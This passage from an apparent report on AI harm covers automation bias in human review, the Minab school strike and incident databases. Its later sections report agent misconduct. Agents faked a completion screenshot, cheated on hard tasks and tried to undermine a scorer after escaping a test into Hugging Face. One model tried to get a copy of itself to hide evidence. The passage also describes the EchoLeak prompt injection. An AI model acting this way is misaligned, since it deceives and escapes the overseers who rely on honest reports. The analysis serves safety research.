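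Anyone can read the Mythos 5 record, which Anthropic has published, but outside investigators need to run the model again to test whether correcting its belief changes what it does. In July, Anthropic was discussing such a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would get all the transcripts and be able to sample from the models involved. The agreement they signed runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. AISI has also said it intends to have METR review its incident.

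Both organisations have made changes that work whether a model is reckless or mistaken, because they limit its ability to reach strangers' computers. AISI is restricting internet access in its exercises and adding monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. Anthropic has strengthened the isolation of its tests and added monitors that halt a run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

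## Can operators catch the machine's errors?

Many laws and company policies let an AI system advise on serious decisions as long as a person has the final say. The system's errors matter much less if that person can notice when it has the wrong goal or a false picture of the situation. Otherwise, their review gives little protection and may make a faulty system look safe enough to use.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people usually can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data-protection law does, but an agency can get round such a rule by having someone approve every decision without looking at it. Seven call for "meaningful" human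 involvement without defining it. The other fourteen stress that officials are free to overrule the machine, which helps only if they can tell when they should.

Green cites evidence that operators often don't catch the machine's errors. Police in London judged a facial-recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overruled advice to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. But Green also mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children.

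Defenders of human review can also argue that without a reviewer, every wrong recommendation takes effect. The dispute is therefore partly about how many errors reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

### Catching errors without adding new ones

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors lets 2 through, while one who catches 30% lets 14 through. Either reviewer can also overturn some of the 980 correct recommendations, as the judges may have done.

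| Reviewer | Wrong advice let through | Correct advice overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 90%, overturns no correct advice | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Catches 30%, overturns no correct advice | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Catches 90%, overturns 2% of correct advice | 2 | about 20 | about 22 |
| Catches 30%, overturns 1% of correct advice | 14 | about 10 | about 24 |

A reviewer who catches nearly every error can still increase the total number of errors by rejecting some correct recommendations, which are far more common than wrong ones. But cancelling a justified air strike or ordering an unnecessary scan usually does less harm than bombing a school or missing a cancer, so a cautious reviewer may be worth having even if the number of errors rises.

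Because of automation bias, reviewers catch a smaller share of the machine's errors. Following wrong advice is an **error of commission**, and missing something the machine did not flag is an **error of omission**. Errors of omission are harder to guard against, because nothing on the screen prompts the person to check.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by planting errors and counting how many of them people accept. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

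| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who accepted all of the last 40 suggestions would have rated 28 correctly, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of such a set right and the inexperienced ones about 62%. So even the best group would do barely better than someone who accepted every suggestion, because they rejected some good suggestions as well as bad ones. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

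A 2026 experiment on errors of omission compared the same people with and without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers first examined 60 cases unaided, then examined them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at these images when using the tool.

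The readers handled false alarms better. Of the 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, they cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Each mark came with a score for how suspicious the area was, and low scores may have reassured them. The researchers recommend that vendors put more effort into avoiding missed cancers than false alarms, since people can dismiss a mark but tend not to search where there is none.

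Experience protected readers more fully in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

Training operators to use AI does not seem to be enough to ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six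 recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, against 84.9% for the others.

After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors did no harm on the three unaltered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each case with bad advice. They had more than 12 minutes per case and other sources to consult, so haste probably does not fully explain the gap.

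### When people do better with AI

These experiments give people wrong advice far more often than a good system would. With realistic error rates, people often do better with AI than without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening supported by AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI-supported group, the AI sorted scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

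Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary screening, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were also no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

This is consistent with the planted errors, because a reader can be more accurate with AI on average and still be very bad at noticing when it is wrong. Suppose a reader is right 80% of the time with good advice, 20% with bad advice and 70% with none. The advice raises the reader's average accuracy as long as it is wrong less than one time in six.

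*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by Vaccaro and two co-authors, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

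The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In one experiment, people working alone identified 81% of birds correctly and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In the same researchers' test on fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Across all the experiments, pairs did better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the machine at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

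This is awkward for policies that use people as a safeguard, because organisations usually adopt a system when it is better or faster than their staff. In a trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiments don't show that removing the reviewer would be safer in a high-stakes setting, because they mostly measure average performance, where ten small mistakes may count for more than one disaster. If an AI makes fewer errors than a person but some of its errors are catastrophic, a reviewer who stops the worst ones may be worth keeping even if they lower the average score. The averages don't show whether reviewers do stop the worst errors.

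### Does skill fade?

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task to notice errors. As Bainbridge argued, people lose skills they rarely use. Colonoscopy allows a direct test of this, because doctors can use AI to spot growths in the bowel and then work without it.

In a Polish study published in 2025, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. After they began using AI routinely, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. Sánchez treats the drop as a warning sign that needs more research, because comparing two periods can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients.

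A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
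|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and for the experienced doctors the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies don't clearly contradict each other, and neither shows whether a longer period with AI would do more damage.

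### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, especially at Bloomberg.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, less than 100 yards from a naval base. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, satellite images showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and markings for children's games.

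In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for choosing targets (Zee News, *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*). Staff reviewed the building again in later years but did not update the database, which still listed it as a military facility.

The US military planned the attack using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence, and helps staff choose and rank targets. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, leaving planners only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets, according to The New Indian Express. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours.

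US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds across the force. Staff had prepared targets in advance and worked in parallel, so checking a single target could take longer than that, but they still had to judge each of the more than 1,000 targets correctly.

Intelligence staff, image specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the school as a target. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in its military status stayed high throughout. The reviewers all relied on the same mistaken classification, so their checks were not independent. If five independent reviewers each caught 30% of errors, only about 3 of 20 wrong targets would get past all of them, but when all five trust one database, a false entry can get past them almost as easily as it would get past one reviewer.

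The Pentagon also had about 200 people working to protect civilians, according to ProPublica, and they helped to draw up "no-strike" lists that included schools. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the teams by 90%. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site.

Counts of the dead differ. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials in giving a count of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gave a total of over 170. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, counted at least 157 killed and 95 wounded in an assessment updated in October. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gave 156 civilians, including 120 children. Hindustan Times, drawing on Bloomberg's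 report, put the number of children at 123.

### Who or what failed at Minab?

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an omission error, a form of automation bias, by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as its makers intended while its users count on a check it doesn't perform. Whether the staff's expectation was reasonable depends largely on how the Pentagon had trained them to use Maven.

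*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They thought the site had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A web search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. Image-comparison software could have shown the new wall, but reviewers normally requested a comparison only after noticing something odd. On this account, the military needed more automated checking.

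Others think the main failure was a problem that predates AI. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on the same subject, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis warned that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

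These explanations depend partly on what would have happened without Maven. Maven made little difference to this target if planners using the same database would have approved the school anyway, but its speed contributed to the deaths if slower planning would have meant fewer targets or time to compare images. Staff reviewed the building in the years before the war and left its database entry unchanged, which suggests that time alone would not have been enough to catch the error. But the rush and the staffing cuts removed the last chances to correct the entry.

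The inquiry, which began in March shortly after President Trump blamed Iran for the strike, could settle some of this. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had released no formal findings after more than 120 days, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

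By October the report had been nearly finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released the report on 26 November. Meanwhile, a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime.

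### Which remedies work?

Thomas Dratsch, lead author of the mammogram experiment, suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions (RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023)). The evidence for the first two is weak. A system can report high confidence in a wrong answer and give a plausible explanation for it, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence ratings nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together.

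**Automated cross-checks** have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

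Unlike a system's rating of its own confidence, the traffic light gave doctors information from outside the system they were checking. But the trial tested the light together with the accuracy figure, so the light may not account for all of the gain. The researchers also planted the errors in one model's advice, so there was no reason to expect the same errors from the other models. In ordinary use, models trained on similar data may make some of the same mistakes, and a green light would then make a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer.

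Even an imperfect cross-check could help a weak reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working unaided catches 30% of 20 wrong recommendations, so 14 get through. With a cross-check that flags 16 of the 20, the same reviewer might catch 90% of the flagged errors but only 10% of the other four. About 5 errors would then get through, even though the reviewer has become much worse at finding unflagged ones. This assumes that the cross-check doesn't raise so many false alarms that the reviewer starts to ignore it.

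Another remedy is to make people **record their own judgement first**. In a 2021 experiment with 199 online participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested interfaces that made people either decide before seeing the AI's advice, request the advice or wait for it. People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with designs that simply explained the advice. They also disliked the designs that worked best, so busy staff may try to get around them. The tasks were about the nutrients in meals, so the approach may work differently with specialists under pressure.

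There is little evidence that more time alone helps operators catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan had plenty of time and still accepted bad advice. The Minab reviewers could not have learned that the database entry was out of date by studying it for longer. More time helps when people can use it to look at new information. If comparing old and new images of a site took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which 50 analysts could do in ten hours.

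**Independent data** would have addressed the error at Minab most directly. A reviewer with recent photographs, a web browser or the analyst's 2019 note could have found the school, even if everyone trusted the database. This reasoning rests on one case, and none of these trials tested it by giving some reviewers a separate source of information. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but that does not show how many anomalies the tools miss.

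Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and to get public approval for its plan, before it uses an algorithm for important decisions. An organisation could gather such evidence by planting known errors, as the medical researchers did, and blocking them from taking effect. Airports already do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If an organisation planted 50 wrong recommendations and its staff caught 15, their estimated catch rate would be 30%, with a margin of error from about 19% to 44%. Even the top of that range is far below the 90% that a safety plan might assume.

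## Which source does most harm, now and as systems improve?

When an organisation is deciding whether to invest next in reviewers, objectives or models of the world, it would help to know which source does most harm across many systems, and whether the answer will change as systems improve. Planting errors can't settle this, because it only shows how well the organisation's own reviewers perform.

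### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of harms and near misses involving AI, with more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used it to look for patterns in the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm. Hoffmann began with more than 200 entries that CSET had analysed in detail. CSET had not picked those entries at random, so Hoffmann then checked the patterns on a random sample of 200.

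This produced six "mechanisms" of harm. Three are unintentional, and in the other three somebody intends harm, by building a harmful system, misusing a harmless one or attacking one.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | Software in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a programme for the disabled |
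| Failure of human oversight | People working with the system fail to catch or overrule its errors | Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does harm in the place where people use it | A gunfire detector in Chicago sent police on so many calls that they reached other emergencies later |

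In the random sample, 89 of the 200 incidents involved an AI failure, far more than any other mechanism. Allowing for the margin of error, the share in the whole database is between about 38% and 51%. For another 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or misused an existing one. Most of the incidents were unintentional.

So the machines' own errors are common in the record. But "AI failure" covers both wrong goals and wrong models of the world, and some wrong goals are classed as integration harm instead. Hoffmann classes Starbucks' scheduling software as integration harm. It cut costs as intended, but gave staff unpredictable shifts because it didn't account for their need for steady hours. The software had a misspecified goal if Starbucks cared about steady hours. Otherwise, it had the goal Starbucks wanted, and the harm came from a conflict between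 the company and its staff. The care-management software that predicted cost could count as either AI failure or integration harm, because its output was biased but its forecasts were accurate.

### Finding the cause of an agent's incident

Some databases also code the technical causes of each incident, but their coders have to rely on public information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups, which coders put down to "distributional bias". With the developer's records, they might have learned whether the instructions to human raters were to blame. Coders may also assign the same cause to two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, even though one began with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign.

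Ezell and colleagues propose a framework that groups the causes of harm from software agents into three levels. **System factors** are the developer's choices, such as training data, learning methods and standing instructions. **Contextual factors** are specific to one use, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page with planted instructions. **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, though the term does not imply a humanlike mind.

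In one example, a coding assistant is adding payments to a website. It might overlook code that already does part of the job, which is an error of observation. It might misunderstand what a subscription is and never write the code for repeat billing. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or choose a good plan but fail to handle errors when carrying it out.

A wrong world model would usually appear as an error of observation or understanding, and many operator errors would appear as contextual factors. A misspecified goal has no fixed category. Ezell and colleagues say that a bad reward function can count as a system factor or a contextual one, and they advise analysts to choose whichever leads to a useful fix. One incident can also have causes at every level. In the Kiro outage, for example, the engineer's broad permissions would be a contextual factor,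 and the agent's choice to delete the environment would be a decision-making error. An analyst could record both without deciding whether Amazon or its critics are right.

The framework produces only hypotheses, and outsiders rarely have the evidence to test them. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal private data. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised that they were not the user's and followed them anyway. Finding out which happened would require the full log of what the model read, wrote and did, and details of Microsoft's defences.

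Such logs may be deleted or never stored. Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues wrote, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an agent handles money or other sensitive tasks.

### Why the counts mislead

Journalists decide much of what enters these databases. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database overrepresents events that attract attention or fit a current debate, and probably underrepresents integration harm. It also misses harm that builds up without a distinct event, as in the care-management case. Wrong goals often do harm this way, so a low count is weak evidence that they are rare.

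The results also depend on how coders classify events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also draws on news articles. It calls an event an incident if AI led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could have. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports "cybersecurity breaches" at outside companies. But the explanation of the entry's label refers to "no realized harm", because the article behind it was mainly about future dangers. Someone classifying the break-ins rather than the article would probably have called them incidents.

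Many cases also have several causes. The Tempe crash would count as both an AI failure and a failure of oversight. If 60 of 100 incidents involve a wrong world model and 60 involve an operator's error, at least 20 involve both. Removing either cause might prevent 60 incidents, but removing both could prevent at most 100.

Entries also differ in how much harm they represent, because some describe one event and others cover many. The database has at least eleven entries for wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition. A study by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, covered more than 18,000 people. Counting entries could make the arrests look like the larger problem.

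The databases do not count uses that went well, so nobody can turn their totals into rates. Suppose reporters find 30 incidents with hospital alarms and 10 with dam controllers. If the alarms made 30 million decisions and the controllers 10,000, the alarms failed once in a million decisions and the controllers once in a thousand.

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capability. The many cases with simple, single-purpose systems show that harm does not require an advanced model, but they do not establish how risk changes with capability. That would require comparing similar uses of weaker and stronger systems.

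### Will better systems fail like accidents?

People who see the objective as the main problem expect AI systems to make fewer factual mistakes as they get better at understanding the world, so that more of the remaining harm comes from systems competently pursuing wrong goals. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation fits this prediction.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect failures more like industrial accidents, in which a system does something erratic that serves no goal. Their method relies on the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same question, because it chooses its words partly at random. They ask the question many times and split the error into two parts:

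error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between each answer and the average. Suppose a dam should release 50 units of water before a storm, and engineers run three controllers many times on the same forecast.

| Releases | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
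| Always 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 40 or 60, equally often | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 46 or 62, equally often | 54 | 16 | 64 | 80 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". They compare a low figure to consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and a high one to an industrial accident.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model wants to survive. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

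The models' errors became less consistent when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be simply because hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had less consistent errors, even though its accuracy was about the same.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

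In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers take this to mean that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistency, as statistical theory predicts. If engineers averaged four independent runs of the controller that releases 40 or 60, its variance would fall from 100 to 25. Averaging would not reduce the error of the controller that always releases 40. The method suits a system that gives advice, but an agent that has deleted a file or opened a gate usually can't try again.

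### What an inconsistent error can hide

A consistent error can come from a fixed false belief as well as from a wrong goal, so what the study calls bias includes both. The controller that always releases 40 may undervalue flood damage, or it may have a stuck gauge. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective would have made the same mistake about the same patient every time.

An inconsistent error can also come from a wrong goal. Suppose an agent should never sabotage its user's work, but does so in a fraction p of its runs. If we score sabotage as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is p, so bias² is p² and variance is p(1 − p). The total error is p, and the incoherence score, which is the share of error from variance, is 1 − p. An agent that sabotages one run in 100 therefore scores 99% for incoherence, whether it was confused in that run or pursuing a goal of its own. Mythos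 5 went ahead with its attack in about 45% of Anthropic's restarts, which would give it a score of about 55%.

The same arithmetic applies to each software test in the coding experiment, but Hägele and colleagues still found a real difference in how errors were spread. Two models that each fail 20% of tests on average can differ in incoherence. It is 0 if a model always fails the same fifth of the tests, and 80% if it fails each test in a fifth of its runs. This difference doesn't show why the models made the errors.

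The study also did not test the situation that worries Russell's side. Its tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believed the models' training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for those tasks. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. The researchers worry that if designers specify the objective badly, the second part will dominate as the other errors shrink.

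Suppose a wrong objective contributes 10 to a system's error and variance contributes 90. If a better system cuts variance to 1, the objective's share rises from 10% to 91%, but the total error falls from 100 to 11. A larger share means more danger only if the more capable system also does more damage with the same wrong goal, as Pan and colleagues' larger networks sometimes did.

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to the paper soon after its release. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM pointed out that a model with tiny errors could score as highly incoherent and still be powerful enough to threaten people. RobertM also argued that most of the experiments on size did not show larger models becoming less consistent. One of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated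 what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

RobertM said that the paper assumed away models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its hidden goal, but if it behaves well throughout testing, it will add nothing to the measured bias.

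A commenter defended the study by arguing that an AI that competently pursues a wrong goal should usually fail in consistent ways, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against that explanation. But the commenter called this "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable AI, which seems about right. Another commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so even a perfect player's moves would vary from game to game.

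*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different objection to the finding about long reasoning. It suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The link between length and inconsistency might then come mostly from the questions rather than the models. Comparing answers to the same question does not rule this out.

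The models tested are also old. Hägele and colleagues did the work in summer 2025, and developers have since released systems that handle much longer tasks. The newer systems might be less consistent because they take more steps, or more consistent because they have learned to correct themselves.

Even if failures become more random, they may not become less serious. The controller that releases 40 or 60 units is right on average, but the valley can flood whenever it releases 40. Random errors are also harder to find in advance. The first test will reveal a fault that appears in every run, but 100 tests will usually miss a fault that appears in one run in 1,000.

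### Agents that acted against their users' intentions

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, gives more support to the view that wrong goals matter. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception.

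Twenty-five cases involved both. In five of them, the agent's deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web application to show that it had finished its task. Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its stated margin of error so its result would not look suspiciously precise.

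Secure AI Now cites METR's figure that agents cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this figure a minimum and concludes that agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The misconduct looks like reward hacking, with a passing score as the proxy for doing the task.

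The list can't show that wrong goals do more harm than mistakes, because METR collected only deliberate acts. An agent that deleted a file because it misread it would not appear, however much damage it did. METR's sources are also uneven. Eighteen cases come from its own tests, where it picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes. METR adds that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

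Cheating also makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
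|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also notes that the wording of a task and the prompts around it can change how often a model cheats, so part of the rate may be due to choices made by the people who set up the test.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how persistent such agents can be. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. According to early accounts, they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Platformer reports that METR later found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could find better ways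 to undermine it.

The agents tried many different ways to fool the scorer, so their measured variance would be high if we compared their actions but very low if we compared their aims. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that long tasks make agents' behaviour aimless. But it is only one incident, and Hägele and colleagues describe a tendency that allows exceptions.

The agents' false belief that the scorer would check the records of their runs also contributed. It did not check them, so the effort to deceive it was pointless. If the agents had known this, they might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would have had just as much reason to cheat on the test.

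Future counts may be even harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

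### What should a safety team fund?

Spending money on a smaller source of harm can prevent more incidents than spending it on the largest. Suppose one source causes 60 incidents a year and another causes 20, and a million dollars would prevent either 5% of the first group or 30% of the second. The team would prevent three incidents by spending the money on the larger source and six by spending it on the smaller one.

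Hoffmann's findings support testing a system under real conditions before a hospital or government agency relies on it, and giving the people it affects a way to challenge its decisions. In Arkansas, nobody found the error until a lawsuit forced the state and its supplier to inspect the software. Hoffmann also recommends assessing a system's likely effects on its surroundings before deployment, because better accuracy would not have helped Starbucks' staff. Agencies that use AI agents would also need to pay for the logs that Ezell and colleagues describe.

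The Hot Mess results are a reason to run each test many times, compare several answers before acting, and keep backups that no agent can reach. Hägele and colleagues argue that if capable models are unlikely to become perfect optimisers of a goal that nobody trained into them, researchers should worry relatively more about bad goals that training does reward. They would shift effort from containing a perfect optimiser to reward hacking and misspecified objectives, rather than work less on wrong goals.

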